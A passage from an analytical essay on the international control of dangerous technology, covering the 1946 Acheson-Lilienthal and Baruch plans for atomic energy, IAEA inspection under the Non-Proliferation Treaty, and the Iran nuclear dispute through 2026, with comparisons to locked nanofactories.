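In all four cases the wish for an independent programme came before the denial of access, and Iran was partly responsible for the denial it faced. The cases therefore give little support to the claim that restriction creates programmes out of nothing. Restriction can still decide whether a hesitant government goes ahead, as with Ariane, or bring private companies into a state's effort, as with Chinese chips. The cases also make these effects look more common than they are, because all four come from countries that did build something. Many countries that could not get a technology went without it, and they left much less for historians to study.

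Denying access is most likely to backfire when the excluded state is rich and skilled enough to build the technology alone, does not depend on the state that excludes it, and wants something that access could have supplied. Europe in 1973 met the last condition best. China is rich, skilled and hard to punish, but it wanted independence as well as chips, so unlimited chip sales would probably have slowed its programme rather than ended it. Denial works better against a country like Taiwan, which would have lost its protector if it had continued its programme.

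Sharing the technology is most likely to backfire when it gives a threatened country skills and machinery that stay useful after it leaves the system. Sharing is safer when the supplier provides something the country needs repeatedly, such as reactor fuel. But the country then risks being cut off, and it will accept that dependence willingly only if it expects deliveries to continue during a dispute.

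CRN's locked nanofactory was meant to share products without sharing skills. A country could use it to make water filters and learn very little about building fabricators, so as long as the lock held, the factory should have been safer to share than a research reactor. But it would not satisfy a government that wanted weapons its neighbours could not veto, as Attlee's did. CRN could only promise such a government that nobody else would have those weapons either, which would work only if the government believed it.

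## The 1946 plans for international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up eventually under a plan in which no country would have them. In return, every country would let an international authority own the world's uranium and run the plants that could make bomb material. No state has come closer to proposing a single administration for a dangerous technology.

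In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, needed a policy to take to it. He appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority in Tennessee, led them. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. The consultants wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that they had expected only to list the options, but agreed on a plan after a month of study. The report became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

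### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants concluded unanimously that inspection could not be the main safeguard. They had started with the obvious scheme, in which governments would renounce atomic bombs, keep their own mines and reactors, and admit inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency polices broadly this scheme today. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, had proposed UN inspection in November 1945 (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

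The main difficulty was that much of the work is the same for peaceful and military purposes. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs, so an inspector has to find out what its owners intend to do with it. That takes many inspectors. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone.

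The Acheson-Lilienthal Report said that able people were unlikely to become inspectors. Looking for signs of bad faith is dreary work, and it would probably attract the sort of people who had once enforced Prohibition. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each government would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

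Nobody had tried nuclear inspection by 1946, so the consultants' claims about it were predictions, and the one about recruits was little more than a guess. Their argument about intentions was stronger, and they based their plan on it.

### What the Authority would own

The 1946 plans would have changed what counted as a violation. Only an Atomic Development Authority would be allowed to mine uranium, so any national uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owners said it was for. Inspectors could establish a violation by finding the mine, without having to judge its owners' motives.

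The Authority would run the dangerous activities, and the consultants wanted to leave as much as possible of the rest to countries and companies. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from that.

| Activity | Who would run it | The consultants' reason |
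|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | Nobody can make a bomb without uranium |
| Enriching uranium, making plutonium | The Authority | These plants produce bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | It has to know what a cheat might discover |
| Power reactors using treated fuel | Countries and companies, under licence | Making a few bombs from one reactor's fuel might take two or three years |
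| Small research reactors | Countries and companies, under licence | They hold too little material for a bomb |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Anyone | They are no use for weapons |

The Authority would lease fuel to the licensed reactors, and its engineers would inspect them while advising the operators. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the country to let the engineers in. The consultants did not say what would happen if the country refused.

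The Authority would have been both a builder and a licensing office, the two roles that CRN later considered. It would also have been bigger than the table suggests, because fuel for the licensed power stations had to come from the Authority's own reactors. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt of licensed power would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous plant, so the Authority would have produced about half of the world's atomic electricity.

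The whole design relied on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with the help of uranium. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from something as common as clay or iron. Nanofactories' main material, carbon, is also common, so this part of the plan would not carry over to them.

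### If a country seized a plant

The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its mines, plants and stockpiles among countries. If a government seized those on its territory, the other countries would have a clear warning and similar plants on their own territory. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants, because any guards would be little more than a token against the host country's army.

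Suppose, with invented figures, that five countries each have a plant holding enough material for ten bombs. If one country seizes its plant, the other four can seize theirs and have enough material for forty. Under the plan, any country could still start an arms race, but the others could start at nearly the same time.

How useful this is depends on how long it takes to turn the material into bombs. A government that had secretly prepared the other parts of a weapon before the seizure might be months ahead, which is why the consultants wanted stockpiles to be small and hard to use. Even a few months would give other governments some time to respond, whereas Gubrud's self-copying factories would give them almost none.

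Spreading the plants also carried a risk that the consultants hardly discussed. The Authority would have put enrichment plants, plutonium reactors and people who knew how to run them in countries that had none of these. If it had later collapsed, more governments would have been close to building a bomb than if it had never existed.

### Denaturing and other technical doubts

The licensed power stations were safe only if nobody could make bombs from their fuel. The consultants planned to "denature" the fuel by mixing in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. Isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a thief could not separate them by ordinary chemistry. The consultants conceded that a country could remove the denaturant, but thought doing so would require complex plants and considerable skill.

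Other scientists almost immediately questioned how much safety denaturing offered. The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946. By 9 April, General Leslie Groves had called together leading scientists from the bomb project to consider the question, according to a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Groves, who had run the project, was among the critics. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the planners gambled on a speculative technical fix and that events have not proved them right.

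That verdict is fairer for plutonium than for uranium. Most power stations today burn uranium-235 heavily diluted with uranium-238, and a country would have to enrich this fuel before it could make a bomb from it. Adding heavier isotopes to plutonium makes a bomb harder to design but doesn't prevent one. Without a way to denature plutonium, the Authority would have had to run the plutonium-burning power stations itself or guard them closely, which would have closed much of the field that the consultants wanted to leave open.

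The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also wrongly described fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, as unlikely to be reproduced on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The mistake would have mattered less than it seems, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and control of uranium would have covered atomic bombs.

### Baruch's plan and the Soviet reply

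President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, his one major change was to add enforcement, which the consultants had deliberately left out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, with no country able to veto it. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a decision, but under Baruch's plan, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a simple majority would decide on penalties for atomic violations.

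Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch left uranium mining and refining to private companies. This weakened the consultants' best idea, because a private uranium mine would no longer have been proof of a violation. Inspectors would again have had to find out where the ore was going.

Baruch presented his plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would exchange scientific information and monitor compliance, and the veto would still apply.

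The two proposals differed most in who would have to act first and bear the risk that the plan might collapse early.

| Collapse | What the United States would have | What the Soviet Union would have |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch's plan, after the first survey | Its bombs and plants, and a map of Soviet uranium | No bombs, and fewer secrets |
| Gromyko's plan, after three months | No bombs, but the plants and staff to make more | A secret programme that nobody had inspected |

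Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected to the order of steps in the American plan. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that under the plan it would have to give up both at the outset.

The consultants had proposed this order before Baruch did. They wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, because the rest of the system depended on them, and they also set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They thought the timing would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether the plan would work, so they left the timetable to diplomats, who then failed to agree on one.

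### The argument over the veto

In public, Baruch and Gromyko argued mainly about the veto. Several Americans, including Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought Baruch had chosen the wrong issue. They pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, a Security Council veto could not stop the others from doing whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. Nor would abolishing the veto make them fight if they were unwilling.

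Baruch's position made some political sense, because a treaty that let a violator veto its own punishment was hard to defend. The veto might also have mattered in a smaller case, such as an illegal reactor in a country under Soviet protection. But Baruch told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he left himself little room to compromise.

The Soviet Union had a good reason to keep its veto. Without it, the Authority would have answered to a majority, and most members of the United Nations then sided with the United States. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American. When the Commission voted at the end of December, ten of its twelve members supported the report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went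 no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The talks continued for almost three more years. Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), records that the Security Council sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947, and that the negotiators admitted in May 1948 that they had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the governments suspended the talks that November.

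### Competing explanations of the failure

Soviet opposition to inspection is one explanation for why the plans failed, but cables from Stalin's personal papers suggest that this explanation is too simple. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). Stalin disliked having foreign missions in the country. In October 1946, however, Skobel'tsyn warned the leadership that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

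These bodies would have belonged to the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union presumably expected to keep its veto. Stalin was therefore willing to propose inspectors he might be able to stop. Holloway thinks the cables show careful attention to how the Soviet position looked, but not that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

Stalin also had reason to fear inspectors even if he did not plan to cheat. American planners did not know where to aim in a war with the Soviet Union, and an honest survey of its mines and plants would have shown them. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection could have been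 thorough enough to satisfy the United States without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

A second explanation is that the United States kept its bombs in the meantime. It had sent most of its soldiers home and was counting on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army. Many officials also expected the monopoly to last. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years, although Bush and a colleague had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one. Officials who trusted Groves's estimate had little reason to give up the advantage early, and Baruch preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions.

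The Soviet bomb programme was also well under way before anyone made an offer. Stalin ordered a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. According to another Wilson Center article, on the edict that created the programme's governing committee, he placed the committee under the highest Soviet wartime authority. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, more trust between the two governments would not have been enough. His account is the most direct evidence there is, but it relies on his memory, late in life, of another man's intentions.

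Secrecy and espionage also made agreement harder. Soviet spies had been taking information from the American project for years, so the scientific knowledge the Authority would have shared was worth less to Stalin than the Americans supposed. When news of the spying broke in February 1946, a month before the consultants finished, public support for sharing atomic information fell sharply. By August, Congress had passed a law that denied this information even to Britain. Historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy towards the Soviet Union.

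Secrecy also misled American officials about their own arsenal. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed that 196 atomic bombs were available, when the country had about seven. Truman did not learn how few there were until 1947. Officials were therefore deciding whether to give up an arsenal without knowing its size. Groves controlled much of the information and could win arguments by telling his opponents they did not know the facts.

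### Whether any version could have been accepted

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure had more than enough causes. They do not think that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved it. But they find it remarkable that the idea got so far. Within a year, a frightening new weapon and a terrible war had turned a proposal that would normally have seemed naive into official American policy.

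"International Control of Powerful Technology" warns that support for schemes for international control can be "tenuous and cynical". Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. By the middle of 1946, Truman's administration was negotiating mainly so that the world would blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed, and the Soviet Union was negotiating for propaganda and for information about the American programme. Sincere supporters gave up too, including Oppenheimer, who had done as much as anyone to design the Authority. In 1947 he asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

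Zaidi and Dafoe are careful about how much they conclude from one case, and they had far better sources for the American side than for the Soviet one. Most of the cables that Holloway describes date from the last three months of 1946, after Stalin had heard the American terms. They show how he responded to Baruch's plan, but not how he would have responded to a better one.

The American plan would have shared the early risk more evenly if Baruch had dropped his demand about the veto, which his critics thought was worthless, and if the United States had stopped making bombs on the day the survey of Soviet uranium began. But the United States would still have held the only bombs during the survey, and Stalin would have had to stop a programme that he had put ahead of almost everything else. His position did not soften later. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic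 Energy* includes a draft directive from November 1948 that told Soviet delegates to treat quotas on atomic production as useless until the weapons were banned.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that success would have required very different circumstances. For example, Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or the two countries might have been equal in both conventional and atomic forces, which would have made it easier to find a bargain that required equal concessions. The two countries did eventually reach rough equality, but through the arms race that the consultants had hoped to prevent. By then each had thousands of bombs to give up, whereas at the start of 1946 the United States had about seven and the Soviet Union had none.

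## National nuclear programmes under international inspection

In 1946 the American consultants rejected a system of national nuclear plants checked by international inspectors. Governments later built a regime that closely resembles it, and that regime has operated for more than half a century. There is therefore far more evidence about it than about the Atomic Development Authority, which was never created.

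### The bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium and plutonium to an international agency, which would store it securely and supply it for peaceful uses. The deposits would also reduce the material available for bombs. Governments agreed on a statute in 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna the next year. The statute allows it to hold nuclear material, but the nuclear powers supplied very little through it, preferring to provide reactors and fuel directly to countries they wanted as friends. The agency instead became an inspectorate that also promotes nuclear energy.

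A Board of Governors, which now has 35 members, votes on whether a country has broken its agreement with the agency. No member has a veto, but the Board itself can impose only mild penalties, such as withdrawing technical help. For anything stronger, it has to report the country to the UN Security Council, where the veto that Baruch and Gromyko argued over still applies.

At first the agency inspected only particular plants, often because a supplier had insisted on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, extended inspection to all the nuclear material in most countries. The five members that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons. All the others promised never to acquire any and to accept the IAEA's safeguards. They got two promises in return:

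- Under Article IV, members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology are to help the others obtain it.
- Under Article VI, all members are to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The exchange is lopsided because countries without weapons renounce them on joining, and inspectors check that they comply, whereas Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and provides no inspectors. Article IV doesn't mention enrichment, so Iran can claim a right to enrich uranium and the United States can deny it. Any member may leave with three months' notice. A country can therefore build an enrichment plant lawfully, under inspection, and withdraw once the plant is running.

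In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) saw some use in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He argued that arms control rarely happens when it limits powerful states, and that a few states with a special status have a reason to stop others from acquiring it. That may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed on little in 1946, wrote the treaty together in the 1960s.

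### How inspectors count

A country begins by giving the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors compare the design with the building to learn where material enters and leaves and where somebody could divert it. They divide the plant into areas small enough to account for separately, and the operator reports every movement of material between them.

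Inspection at a power station is mostly counting. Fuel arrives in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, and inspectors check that none is missing. Between visits, numbered seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record the pool where used fuel cools. A government could still cut a seal or cover a camera, but the inspectors would find out.

Enrichment plants are harder, and so are reprocessing plants, which dissolve used fuel to extract its plutonium. They handle gases, liquids and powders, which have to be weighed and sampled. At intervals the operator stops to take stock, and the inspectors calculate

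material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 200 kg, receives 700 kg, ships 650 kg and finishes with 247 kg, then 3 kg is missing. It may have stuck to the inside of the pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or somebody may have taken it.

The IAEA measures losses of nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also sets a target for how soon it should detect a loss, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon.

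| Material | Significant quantity | Target for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The figure for plutonium is not especially strict. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, although its makers would have needed somewhat more to allow for waste.

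Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If its measurements have an error of 1%, the yearly balance has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it were at least about 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs.

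Taking stock every month helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. One per cent of a month's plutonium is about 6.7 kg, so by the same calculation they could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. Monthly checks help less against someone who takes a little each month. If a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time, the monthly errors still add up to 80 kg over the year.

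For this reason, inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras, seals and their own instruments. But at a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, for months before the operators found the leak in April 2005. The liquid stayed inside a sealed concrete cell, and the plant's accounts had by then begun to show a shortfall.

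The consultants of 1946 drew the line between safe and dangerous activities in roughly the right place. Inspection works well for power stations and much less well for the plants they wanted an international authority to own. The consultants were too pessimistic about staffing, at least for the kind of inspection that governments eventually accepted. The IAEA covers well over a thousand sites with a few hundred inspectors, roughly the number they expected a single enrichment plant to need.

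### Failures and repairs

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. It had not joined the NPT, and the IAEA did not inspect the reactor. The main exporters began meeting in London the next year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on common conditions of sale, so that buyers could no longer seek out the supplier with the weakest conditions, and promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Since 1992 the group's rules have generally barred nuclear sales to any country that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, unless that country accepts inspection of all its nuclear activities. In 2008, at American urging, the members exempted India from this rule, which suggested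 that a country with enough diplomatic support could stay outside the treaty and still buy reactors.

Export rules could not stop the theft of designs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium together in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. From 1972 to 1975 A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. He copied centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers and took them to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His smuggling network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

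Urenco's critics can argue that spreading secret work across three countries gave a thief more places to steal from. Its defenders can reply that the leak came from careless security at a Dutch firm, which a Dutch national programme would also have employed. Either way, a joint programme to build the first nanofactory would face the same risk of theft.

In 2004, after Khan's network came to light, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear weapons technology away from terrorists and other private groups. In 2007, Hughes complained that most countries had not brought their laws into line with such international rules.

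Iraq exposed a different weakness. It belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never entered. Iraq had been using calutrons, huge electromagnets that separate isotopes, which the Americans had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as obsolete. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors couldn't look for a factory based on an unknown principle, but the inspectors in Iraq had missed a method that had been known for decades.

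The IAEA had been checking what countries declared, with little power to look for anything else. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which a country also declares its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit with a day's notice, or sometimes two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. Under the protocol, an undeclared centrifuge workshop is itself a violation, which restores part of the consultants' best idea. The protocol is voluntary, but about 140 countries have brought it into force.

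Hughes attributed part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 to the UN's inability to force Iraq to cooperate. But inspectors had returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States did not believe the inspectors, invaded less than two weeks later, and found no such programme either.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused their request to see two more sites and gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it shut down its reactor in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United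 States accused it of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Inspectors had detected North Korea's violations more than thirteen years before its first nuclear test, so better accounting of nuclear material would not have prevented it. Enforcement was difficult because China was unwilling to see its neighbour collapse and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The Security Council declared in 2009 that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but governments have never agreed on a penalty for leaving.

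### Iran from 2015 to 2026

In July 2015 Iran accepted much tighter limits than the NPT imposes, and in return the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany agreed to lift sanctions. NDTV's *Explained* gives the main limit as enrichment to no more than 3.67% uranium-235 for 15 years. Iran could also keep no more than 300 kg of this uranium, containing about 11 kg of uranium-235, which is less than half the amount the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

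The limit on the stockpile mattered as much as the limit on enrichment, because most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. By the standard formula, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, enriching to 3.67% takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons. Enriching to 60% takes about 98%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favoured the deal, estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to collect enough material for one weapon, was more than a year while the limits held. Turning the material into a working bomb would take more time.

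The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had done what it promised. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors still reported that Iran was complying. According to Brookings' *The road to the Israel-Iran war*, Iran exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019 and resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant, that November. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation then put the breakout time at three to four months. In 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching to 60%.

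On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had never explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined on 21 June. Seventeen months later inspectors still had not seen the plant. Fakti's *IAEA warns about Iran*, citing a confidential document, reported that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

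The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says the agency believes more than 200 kg is still at one site, but no inspector has been able to check. The strikes wrecked the known enrichment plants and ended the accounting through which other governments knew how much uranium Iran had and where it was.

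France, Germany and Britain began restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, as iNFOnews' *Long, fraught timeline of Iran nuclear tensions* recounts. They used a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear agreement, known as snapback, that was designed to prevent a veto from blocking the sanctions. Once a party complained, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China could not block the sanctions but refused to recognise them, and the sanctions did not bring the inspectors back.

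The United States and Iran held three rounds of talks in early 2026. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* that Iran offered to pause enrichment, to limit it later to what its reactors needed, and to accept monitoring. The Omani mediator said a deal was within reach. On 28 February, two days after the third round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 2 March that the agency saw no structured programme to make nuclear weapons.

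In June the two governments signed an interim memorandum, and IAEA chief Grossi said he was confident that his inspectors would return (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). Fighting broke out again fifteen days after the June ceasefire, and by late November Iran's foreign minister said the memorandum was no longer under discussion (*Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ'*, on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới).

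On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The last such report, in 2006, led to years of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Within two weeks Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). They were still debating withdrawal in mid-November, Euronews reported (*Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

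Iran now refuses to let inspectors into the bombed sites until the war has permanently ended. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that a deputy foreign minister suggested the Americans might want the inspections to learn how well their bombs had worked. The excuse suits Iran, but it resembles the Soviet fear in 1946 that a survey would produce a list of targets. Gulf News found no verified evidence that Iran had used the inspectors' absence to move towards a bomb.

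Supporters of inspection can point out that the inspectors did their job. They confirmed that Iran was complying, then reported its breaches until the bombing began. The 2015 deal broke down because a government withdrew. Critics can reply that Iran accumulated enough uranium enriched to 60% for ten bombs while inspectors watched, and that a treaty that does not clearly forbid this is too weak. Both arguments seem right. The inspectors gave other governments several years' warning, but those governments could not agree on how to respond.

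Iran also dominated the NPT's review conference, which members hold about every five years and run by consensus. It ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document, the third in a row to do so. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected plants. According to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*, negotiators had also removed an expression of concern about North Korea and a call for talks to replace New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February.

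How much this matters is disputed. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) saw the three failures as deadlocks over single regional issues, which would leave the rest of the treaty fairly healthy. The conference's president called the latest failure disastrous. Nothing changed legally, because the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. But countries that gave up weapons in exchange for Article VI were left without a disarmament plan or an agreement to keep talking.

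### Shared plants and the fuel bank

Some governments have tried to reduce the number of national enrichment plants by sharing them. Urenco is the most successful example. West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing centrifuges, and since the 1970s they and Britain have enriched uranium through this one company, which the three governments supervise together.

After Khan, Urenco became more careful about who could learn from its machines. Plants in the United States and France now use its centrifuge technology as a "black box": the host country can run the machines but has no access to their design. This is the closest existing equivalent of CRN's locked nanofactory. The arrangement has worked so far, but the customers are nuclear powers with little reason to steal the design.

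The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, a small version of what Eisenhower proposed in 1953, is meant to reassure countries that have no enrichment plant. A country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy from the bank at the market price. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fuel a large reactor for three years. Donors including the American investor Warren Buffett, the United States and the European Union gave about $150 million for it, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019.

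There is little sign that the nuclear fuel bank has changed any country's plans. Most countries with nuclear power were already buying their fuel abroad when it opened, because the market is reliable and an enrichment plant is expensive. Those that built their own plants, such as Brazil, Japan and Iran, wanted independence, prestige or the option of a weapon. The bank sells only to countries in good standing with the inspectors. This rule is sensible, but it excludes Iran, which has the strongest reason to expect a supplier to cut it off.

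In February 2026 American officials said that they had offered Iran "free nuclear fuel forever" and that Iran had refused and insisted on enriching its own uranium. The officials took this as proof of bad faith. It may have been, but Eurodif and the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 had given Iran reason to doubt that the free fuel would arrive. Davenport noted that it was unclear whether the negotiators had discussed guarantees of supply.

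### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are now nine: the five that the treaty recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. They had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to figures from a Stockholm research institute cited by The Straits Times. The total had fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, though mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War.

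The difference between nine and twenty does not measure what the treaty achieved, because forecasters in the 1960s were largely counting countries that could build a bomb, and many of those may never have wanted one. Kennedy was also arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to alarm people.

Of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has gone on to build them. But this could be true even if the treaty had no effect, because countries that wanted bombs could refuse to sign, as Israel, India and Pakistan did. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this by estimating how willing each country was to make such commitments. They still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. This is useful evidence, although nobody can observe a government's willingness directly.

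Other scholars give more credit to alliances. West Germany and Japan were rich, skilled and close to a nuclear-armed rival, and the United States promised to defend both. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes under American pressure. Trager also thought security guarantees had eased the fears of countries that the treaty might otherwise have left exposed. But Britain and France built bombs despite having American protection, and Sweden gave up a serious weapons programme in the 1960s without belonging to any alliance.

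The two explanations are hard to separate because inspections and American promises and threats probably made each other more effective. An American promise to defend Japan was more convincing when Japan's neighbours were under inspection too, and the United States could more easily threaten an ally with sanctions when inspectors supplied the evidence. The treaty also made it easier for a country to forgo nuclear weapons, since it could do so without wondering what every neighbour was building.

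Argentina and Brazil were rivals, both had secret enrichment programmes, and neither had joined the NPT. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian rule, they set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. The IAEA inspects the same plants, so each country is checked by both an international body and the neighbour with most to fear from it. Both countries joined the NPT later in the decade.

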